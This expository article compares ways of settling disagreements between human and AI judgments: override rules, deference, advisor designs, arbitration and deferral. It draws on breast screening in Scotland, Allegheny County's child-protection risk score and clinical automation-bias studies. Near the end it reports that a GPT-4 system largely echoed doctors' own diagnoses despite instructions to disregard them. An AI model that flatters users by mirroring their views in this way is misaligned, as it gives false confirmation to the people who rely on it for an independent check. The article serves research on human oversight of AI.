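# Who decides when a human and a machine disagree: simple override rules and shared decision designs

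## What it means for a human and a machine to disagree

In medicine, law, child protection and aviation, people and computer systems now often judge the same case. The two judgments mostly match. When they do not, a written rule, a third person or habit determines which one takes effect. Researchers in several fields have compared these arrangements, usually by counting how many cases each one gets right.

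When Barbara attended breast screening in the north-east of Scotland, the hospital's radiologists saw no sign of cancer on her scan, but Mia, an AI tool on trial there, flagged it. Doctors then found a 6 mm tumour that might otherwise have gone unseen until her next routine scan three years later, according to the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women whose scans were checked by both the usual human readers and the AI. The AI flagged 1,345 scans for recall where the human readers had decided not to recall the woman for tests. Doctors looked at those scans again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers.

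Barbara would have had no further tests if the first human reading had been final. If the hospital had followed the AI's output instead, it would have recalled her and 1,344 other women, nearly all of whom have no known cancer.

Barbara's scan was a disputed case, meaning one on which the human and the machine, judging separately, give different answers. The judgments must be separate because, if a doctor sees the machine's answer first, nobody can say afterwards what the doctor would have concluded without it. The Scottish readers could not see the AI's result during the ordinary reading, so their answer was their own. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, start from a similar case, a CT scan that a physician judges normal and an AI system flags. They concede that the word "disagreement" may make the machine sound like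 a person, but they use it to mean only that the system's output diverges from what the clinician would do.

### Five designs

Under an override rule, the human's decision stands in every disputed case. The machine's output may be recorded, but it never changes the outcome.

Under a deference rule, by contrast, the machine's answer prevails whenever the person and the machine disagree. The person's judgment then never affects the outcome, because in all other cases the two answers are the same.

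In an advisor design, a person sees the machine's answer, may reconsider, and then decides. In some versions the person writes down a first judgment before seeing the answer, and in others the person sees the answer from the start.

Arbitration sends a disputed case to another person or a panel. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) evaluates a simple version in which one person and one machine judge independently and a second person breaks any tie.

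Deferral uses a rule, often learned from past cases, to assign each case to the human or the machine. Machine-learning researchers call the learned rule a rejector. A traditional rejector either accepts the model's prediction or passes the case to an expert. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) extends this design.

Working arrangements can combine arbitration with an override rule. The Scottish hospital used arbitration when the AI flagged a scan that the readers had passed. When the readers wanted to recall a woman and the AI's output was negative, the readers' decision overrode the AI's.

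### Two meanings of "the human prevails"

When a hospital says its doctors have the final say, it could mean more than one design. Under an override rule in the strict sense, the doctor's first judgment stands whatever the machine's output. The accuracy of the final decisions then equals the doctor's own accuracy, and a better machine would not improve it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes this rule as a final decision that copies the human's answer in every case.

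Or the hospital may mean that the doctor looks at the machine's answer, reconsiders and then decides. In this advisor design, the doctor judges between their own first answer and the machine's, and accuracy can rise or fall.

In experiments on advice, people give too little weight to an adviser's estimate and too much to their own. One explanation, set out in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), is that people know their own reasoning better than anyone else's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports estimates consistent with the same habit when the advice comes from an AI.

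But people also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer over their own right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. Even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions and planted the errors, so the figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

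The two meanings can therefore give different human judgments on the same case. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked people to judge 3,957 items from tasks relevant to overseeing AI, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human one. On items the AI model got wrong, raters working without help were right 36.7% of the time, while those who chose from a list of the model's candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Raters with the list did better on items the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is observational, so it does not show how much of the drop the help caused, but the drop occurred in the cases where a human check is worth having.

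### A thousand cases

Comparing designs requires a joint record, which shows the answers the human and the machine gave separately on the same cases, along with the correct answers. Here is an invented one for 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The human alone gets 800 right and the machine alone 850. They differ on 250 cases, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each. An arbiter who always picked the right answer would get those 250 plus the 700 that both got right, for a total of 950.

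If an imperfect arbiter settles a share *p* of the 250 disputed cases correctly, the total number of correct decisions is 700 + 250*p*. This exceeds the human's 800 when *p* is more than 100/250, or 40%, and the machine's 850 when *p* is more than 150/250, or 60%. These thresholds equal the success rates of the two simplest rules on the disputed cases, 40% for the override rule and 60% for the deference rule.

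For any record with two possible answers, let *h* be the number of cases only the human gets right and *m* the number only the machine gets right. To beat the human, a combined system must settle more than *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the disagreements correctly, and to beat the machine, more than *m*/(*h* + *m*). These shares add up to 100%, so one is above half unless the human and the machine are equally accurate. Here, settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 825 correct answers on average. That is already better than the human alone, so a combined system that only beats its human member is not very impressive. It is harder to achieve complementarity, where the combined decision is more accurate than both the human alone and the machine alone, which here requires at least 851 correct answers.

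The same arithmetic works for a doctor in an advisor design. Suppose she switches to the machine's answer in 80% of disputes and is no better than chance at picking which ones. She gains 120 of the 150 cases where the machine was right, loses 80 of the 100 where she was right, and ends with 840 correct answers. Switching blindly at any rate leaves her between 800 and 850. To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad. If she switches in 80% of the disputes where the machine is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, she reaches 800 + 120 − 30 = 890. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the choice this way, treating the ability to tell right advice from wrong as separate from a general readiness to accept it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove theorems about when a human and a machine together outperform either alone.

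Their clinical data include one study in which people deciding with AI help did worse than the AI alone and one in which they did better. In the first, radiologists read knee scans, saw the output of a simulated AI and then made a final decision. Their first reading differed from the AI's answer 507 times, and their final decision was right in 49% of those cases. They needed more than 44% to beat their own first readings and more than 56% to beat the AI, so they improved on themselves but would have done better by deferring to the AI. In the second, endoscopists used a real AI tool to judge video clips of bowel lesions. They were more accurate than the tool, so the final decisions had to be right in more than 58% of disagreements to beat the endoscopists alone and more than 42% to beat the AI. They were right in 69% of 2,572 disagreements, which beat both.

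How often each side is right when they disagree depends on the particular people and the particular machine, and a general belief about which is better won't predict it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. A rule that let the radiologists override the AI would be very hard to improve on there. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the AI did better than the experts. Only the AI was right on 32 of 89 items, and only the expert majority was right on 13.

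### Errors that both make

In 50 of the 1,000 cases, the human and the machine are both wrong. They give the same answer, so no dispute arises and nothing prompts anyone to look again. A rule that applies only to disputed cases cannot correct these errors, so even if it settles every dispute correctly, at most 950 cases end up right.

For given human and machine accuracies, the ceiling falls as error correlation rises, meaning the degree to which the two err on the same cases. If the errors in the example were independent, the human, with a 20% error rate, and the machine, with 15%, would be expected to both be wrong on 3% of cases, or 30. They are both wrong on 50, so their errors are somewhat correlated. If all 150 of the machine's errors were also human errors, with both accuracies unchanged, a perfect arbiter would score 850, no better than the machine alone.

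Shi and colleagues found that people and the AI model were both wrong on 22% of the items. That is a high rate, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that both found hard. Two AI models shared more errors with each other than either shared with people, so a second model would have been a worse partner than the human raters.

A human and a machine can make the same mistake even when the human hasn't seen the machine's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who never saw the AI's wrong diagnosis still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations, compared with 29 of 51 among physicians who saw it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the concern that an advisor design can turn a disagreement into a shared error. Agreement can also reassure a doctor who should be worried. Pozzi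 and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for this and use it as part of their argument against settling disputes by ranking authorities.

Correcting shared errors requires reopening cases on which human and machine agree, which risks spoiling right answers. The endoscopists in the bowel study sometimes abandoned an answer that they and the AI had both given. They corrected 245 of 1,371 shared errors and spoiled 173 of 6,637 shared right answers, a small net gain. In the 1,000-case example, a second look that spoiled 2% of the 700 shared right answers would lose 14, so it would have to correct more than 14 of the 50 shared errors to produce a net gain.

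The limit is less strict when there are more than two possible answers, because the human and the machine can then disagree even when both are wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a human–AI team may then choose an answer that neither first proposed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians three main categories to choose from, and in only 14 of 499 disputes the clinician's final diagnosis matched neither the AI's nor their own earlier one. The second reading came three months after the first, so a few of these clinicians may simply have changed their minds.

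### Why accuracy is only one standard

Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad, although a missed cancer is a much graver error than an unnecessary recall. In the 1,345 disputed scans in Scotland, the readers' original decision not to recall was right, as far as anyone yet knows, for 1,334 women and wrong for 11. After the extra review, the doctors had found the 11 cancers but had also recalled 44 women in whom they found none, which reduced the number of right decisions to 1,301. By plain accuracy, the review made things worse and the hospital should have let the first reading stand, but hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

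A comparison of designs has to consider how serious each kind of error is as well as how many errors occur. It also has to include the delay a design adds before anyone can act, the labour of the extra readers, and who is accountable if the decision turns out badly.

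## Child protection workers who may override a risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse. For the other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family's home. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that gives each household a score from 1 to 20.

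The score reflects how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the family (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A score of 20 puts a child among the riskiest 5% of past cases. But fewer than half of the children with that score are later taken from home, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of the tool published by the American Civil Liberties Union.

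The screener reads the allegation and the family's records before running the tool. The model scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score, or a label in its place. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, and the county's own account describe these rules:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default | What it takes to depart from the default |
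|---|---|---|---|
| Score 18–20, at least one child under 16 | "High risk" label, no number | Investigate | A supervisor's approval |
| Score 1–12, all children 7 or older | "Low risk" label, no number | Do not investigate | No special approval |
| All others | The number | None | – |

The county uses a graded override, in which staff can always overrule the machine but doing so gets harder as its estimate of risk rises. A screener who thinks a score of 17 is too high can simply recommend no investigation. At 18, if there is a child under 16, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor has to agree to cancel it. Only decisions against investigating get harder in this way, presumably because the county fears a missed case more than a needless visit.

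Screeners often cancel the default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they accepted it for 61% of the referrals marked for automatic investigation, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They had already seen the label when they decided, so this is an advisor design as well as an override rule, and the 61% does not measure independent agreement.

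The tool was still in use in autumn 2026, according to Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county now describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years, a broader term than removal by a court. By 2021, according to the ACLU audit, child welfare agencies in at least 26 states had considered predictive tools, and jurisdictions in at least 11 were using them. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were among the users in 2024. Oregon stopped using its tool and California dropped plans for one, both after worries about the effect on racial disparities.

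### When the scores were wrong

When the tool was new, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros in place of the real values in families' records, so the scores were calculated from false inputs. The county later fixed the fault and has since replaced that version of the model. An ethics board would probably not let researchers show false risk scores to people handling real reports of neglect, so the accident provided evidence that would be hard to get from an experiment.

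De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score shown on the screen. They used data up to December 2017 and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, leaving 11,802 referrals where the screener could choose whether the county investigated.

Staff investigated 66% of the families that the tool flagged for default investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the difference between correct and mistaken flags was a little larger than nine points, which is still modest. Some of the investigations that followed mistaken flags may have been justified by the call itself, since screeners sent investigators in about 45% of all such cases.

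Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15% of the others. This is a useful check because investigators do not see the score. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear correction except at the top of the range.

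The screeners may have sided with the correct score without spotting the errors. The correct score summarises records that they could read for themselves, so a screener who paid little attention to the tool and judged from the records would also tend to agree with the correct score. Families who should have had the flag were investigated at about the same rate whatever score appeared, which fits this explanation. But the tool did have some influence. After its introduction, the investigation rate for families whose correct score called for the flag rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate hardly changed.

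The study also defines a "wrong" score narrowly, as one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. It shows that people can compensate for a miscalculated score, but it is harder to establish whether they judge risk better than a model that is working correctly.

### Overrides and racial disparities

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. If screeners override the score more readily for some families than others, their discretion could widen that gap. It could also narrow a gap that the model creates.

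Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared screeners' decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to be used without people. The two gaps are also hard to compare because following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, well above the screeners' rate for either group.

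Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Referrals involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points, or 31%. The reduction was 48% with the score and other features of the referral held constant. It was largest among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the default usually applies and overriding is hardest. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction at high scores lasted. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

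These results are compatible. The racial gap was smaller when screeners had the tool than when they didn't, and probably smaller than the tool alone would have produced. The biggest improvement came where the county had restricted screeners' discretion, so the results don't suggest that more discretion is always fairer.

Critics mainly object to the score that the supervisor is asked to override. The ACLU audit describes a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the whole household is labeled "high risk". Under this policy, 33% of Black households count as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that worked with the ACLU, also reports a concern that the tool was permanently flagging parents with disabilities, which the US Department of Justice shared. Even if a supervisor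 cancels one investigation, the same history will raise the family's score at the next report.

Setting the cut-off and choosing the data are policy decisions too. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines how the county consulted people about the tool. The county's process evaluation lists service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the outside participants, but not parents who had been investigated.

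### Missing outcomes

If a supervisor cancels a default investigation and no court removes the child over the next two years, the county still can't tell from its records whether the override was right. The records would look the same if someone was hurting the child and nobody reported it again.

If the investigation goes ahead, it can affect the outcome used to judge the score. A high score looks right if a court removes the child, although the investigation helped bring the case to court. The score looks wrong if the investigator arranges help and the child stays at home, although the visit may be why the child was safe. The county never sees what would have happened to the same family under the other decision, so any joint record is incomplete for every family.

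This makes claims about accuracy easy to overturn. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it. With corrected data from the county, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used foster care placement within six months as a proxy for whether a case needed investigating. They counted a case as missed if the county did not investigate and a child entered care in that time, and an investigation as needless if no child did. After the county began using the tool, the rate of missed cases fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families, and the rate of needless investigations fell by 4% for both. Needless investigations rose among cases with the highest scores, however, as would be expected from a default in favour of investigating.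 The measure also does not distinguish visits that helped a family from visits that only frightened one.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A better test needs an outcome recorded outside the child protection agency for all reported children, whether or not they were investigated. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a Colorado county (Larimer, according to Allegheny County's account) and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen half or so of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, again based on the predicted risk of removal. The team saw no score for the other households. No score set a default decision or required a supervisor's approval to override, so the team could ignore any score.

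The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the tool, a difference just within the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046). Injury admissions alone fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.068). Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. The effect is small for an average child, but the tool is cheap and serious harm is concentrated in few children.

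The teams chose different children to investigate but, oddly, did not investigate more children overall or more children with high scores. The children they did not investigate went on to have fewer of these hospital visits than uninvestigated children in the control group, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and so freed the team to consider whether something had changed.

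They also asked whether compulsory investigation at the top score would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no tool, but only 0.1 above when it did. A rule like Allegheny's would therefore have caught children whom unaided teams missed, but added little for teams with the tool, which had already caught most of them. This comparison rests on few children (p = 0.070).

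Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the tool do better than either people or the tool alone, which would be complementarity. They compared people using the tool with people alone in a randomised trial. They could only simulate the comparison with the tool alone, because the law did not allow the tool to decide. The difference in that simulation was too small to distinguish from chance, though their assumptions favoured the tool.

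The trial's results on race are less certain than they first appeared. An earlier draft reported a highly statistically significant drop in health disparities between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how a statistical command handled the data, and the corrected estimate could be due to chance. The sample included only 170 Black children.

### Why people could overrule the score sensibly

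In both counties, the workers had information that the model lacked. Allegheny's screeners had the details of the call and could open the original records, including those that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. Colorado's model had no information about the current allegation. When the score was available, the Colorado teams' notes referred more often to timing and change, with words such as "new" and "prior" (up 4.3 percentage points, p = 0.039). The workers' extra information is the best-supported explanation for why overriding worked, although nobody has tested this directly by giving the same score to workers who lack that information.

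Screeners' experience may matter as much as their access to records. Those in the faulty-score study had learned to read the records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

They also think it helped that screeners had time to look through the records, but they did not measure this. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Teams probably talked longer because those cases were harder, so this does not show that extra time would improve a decision. The effort of disagreeing with the tool may discourage overrides. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews in which some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work or felt pressure to follow the tool.

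The evidence is weakest for the idea that people need a visible reason to doubt the score. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation and did not display its inputs, and screeners told interviewers that they did not know which data it used. They could find a reason to doubt a score only by comparing it with the family's record. This may be why staff compensated better for scores that were too low. A low score clearly conflicts with a long history, but a high score for a family with a short history might reflect something the screener has overlooked.

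*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers departed from a score, they criticised the algorithm for relying too much on the past and having too little information about the family's situation. These criticisms could be justifications for decisions already made, and the caseworkers seldom changed their decisions to match the score. They disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones, the same ranges for which Allegheny County sets defaults.

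## Doctors who decide after seeing the AI's answer

Allegheny County cannot find out what would have happened to a family if its staff had decided differently. Medical researchers can often avoid this problem by using cases with a known diagnosis. They ask a doctor for an answer, show the doctor the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. For every case, they can then see whether the doctor and the AI were each right and how the doctor responded to the advice.

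Campagner and colleagues analysed seven data sets collected in this way. The doctors judged knee scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), spinal X-rays and four kinds of endoscopy (examination of the gut with a camera). Two of the studies used a real AI tool. The other five used a simulated one, so its accuracy does not represent that of any actual product.

### Eight possible outcomes

When a diagnosis has two possible answers, the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. These are the counts for the two studies introduced earlier, of radiologists reading knee scans and endoscopists judging colorectal (bowel) lesions:

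| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Knee scans | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error stands | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Doctor corrects shared error | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Doctor rejects right advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Doctor accepts right advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Doctor accepts wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
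| Right | Wrong | Right | Doctor rejects wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Doctor abandons shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer stands | 947 | 6,464 |
| | | | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

The four middle rows are the disputed cases. The four rows that begin with "Right" are the cases the doctors got right on their own. For the knee scans, these add up to 1,181 out of 1,548, or 76%. The AI was right in 1,242 cases, or 80%, and the final decision was right in 1,196, or 77%. Seeing the AI's answers therefore improved the radiologists' accuracy by one percentage point and left them three points behind the AI.

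The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disputes, and the AI was right in 238 of those. They switched in the other 67 and were right in 46, so they chose fairly well which advice to accept but accepted very little of it. Another 47 correct decisions would have put them ahead of the AI.

The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 1,367 of their 2,572 disputes, or more than half. In these disputes, they gave up a correct first answer 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the radiologists, but they also accepted 77% of the AI's correct advice, compared with the radiologists' 16%. The endoscopists gained 287 correct decisions from the disputes and another 72 from reconsidering cases on which they and the AI had agreed. Their final accuracy was 80%, up from 77% before they saw the AI's answers and higher than the AI's 73%.

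If a hospital counted only how often its doctors fell for wrong advice, it would conclude that the radiologists were using the AI better.

### The dominance trap

The same calculations for all seven data sets give these results:

| Task | AI | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Disputes where doctors kept their answer | Right when they kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
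| Bleeding risk in the gut | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Knee scans | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Spinal fractures | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

Only the last three show complementarity. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, although for spinal fractures the margin was only three correct answers out of 288. Where the AI was more accurate, the doctors improved on their first answers but remained less accurate than the AI.

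Campagner and colleagues argue that when an AI is much more accurate than the doctors, the doctors step in less and its errors go uncorrected. They call this a "dominance trap". They refer to such errors as "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who can see that he has just broken his leg knows he probably won't go. According to their theorems, doctors working with a more accurate AI can generally beat it only if they are right more than half the time when they insist on their own answer. The doctors in the four unsuccessful studies did not meet this condition.

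The name fits the results, but the counts do not support the explanation. In the four unsuccessful studies, the doctors rejected 85% to 91% of the AI's wrong advice, so they were quite willing to overrule it. They fell short because they also rejected 59% to 84% of its right advice.

A better AI also makes complementarity harder to achieve for a simpler reason. As the AI improves, it is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the doctor. If she keeps her own answer as readily as before, a larger share of the answers she keeps will be wrong. To add anything, she has to overrule the AI more selectively, which is difficult if she doesn't know how good it is.

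Seven studies are also too few to establish the pattern. Both studies with a real AI succeeded and four of the five with a simulated one failed, so the difference could be due to the tools. The small-bowel study failed narrowly, as the final decisions scored only 21 lower than the AI out of 4,480.

What a hospital should do depends on whether its doctors accept too much of the AI's advice or too little. Campagner and colleagues suggest making the AI take more effort to use, for instance by requiring doctors to commit to an answer before they see its advice. Doctors in all seven studies had already done that. If they were rejecting too much good advice, requiring more effort might make the problem worse. The paper also suggests training doctors on examples of the AI's errors, which looks more promising because it could help them tell good advice from bad.

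### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, set up a version of GPT-4 to offer a diagnosis and comment on the doctor's reasoning. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them. The percentages are shares of the available points, not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

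One group of doctors could use the AI from the start. The other group first wrote their own answers using conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, then pasted those answers and the case into the system. In both groups, the system could list where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed and briefly critique each diagnosis. The doctors could then question the system before submitting their final answers.

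Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median). Using the AI improved the doctors' scores, but neither group that used it differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI's score.

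The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI's view second, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case again. The trial also did not test whether setting out the disagreements helped, because both groups had that feature. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because doctors who used the standard model in an earlier trial with the same cases did not improve significantly. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience could account for some of the difference.

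The AI's comments sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's view, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they saw it, and rose in 52.

When the doctor answered first, her answer also influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' initial diagnoses with the AI's in a sample of 58 cases. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% of those where the AI had, even though the model's instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. A doctor who shares her diagnoses before getting the AI's opinion may therefore get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation.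 Giving the AI the case without her answer would avoid this.

### When the advice is wrong

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how bad advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

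For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop on the affected ones was about 28 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the flawed recommendations and 90.5% with the error-free ones.

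However, no group in this trial worked without the AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than if they had worked alone. Even a doctor who spotted an error and ignored the recommendation would have missed the help that the other group received, which may explain some of the gap.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but accuracy dropped so steeply that the lack of a right suggestion is unlikely to explain all of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, a much larger drop than among the very experienced. Dratsch and colleagues had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the readers would come to trust the supposed AI.

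Citations can also make advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a source that supported it, the physicians were much more likely to adopt a right answer (77% versus 34%) but much less likely to resist a wrong one (35% versus 92%). The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice was therefore 12 points with a supporting source, compared with 26 points without one. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

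### An AI that gets worse

A hospital's AI may work well for months and then develop a fault. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and then 0% on the next three sets of ten.

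Half of the participants saw each recommendation before answering. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Across both groups, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The second group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse, which suggests that the advice, rather than harder recordings, caused most of the fall. From the second set of ten onward, the final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers.

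The last ten recordings are an unusually clear test of automation bias. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with the participants only when they were right, and every switch to its answer was a mistake. An override rule would have preserved all their right answers.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first became less confident in their first answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

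The AI's decline was faster and more complete than a real fault would probably be. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the bad advice and the mismatched display on the final result.

Doctors may not notice an AI's mistakes even when they have evidence of the outcomes. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did not work for either in the second. The physicians had information that contradicted the AI's classifications but did not use it to override them. In the second experiment, they also did not realise that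 the treatment was useless.

### Whether forming a view first helps

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's seem likely to be harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were noticeably more likely to follow it.

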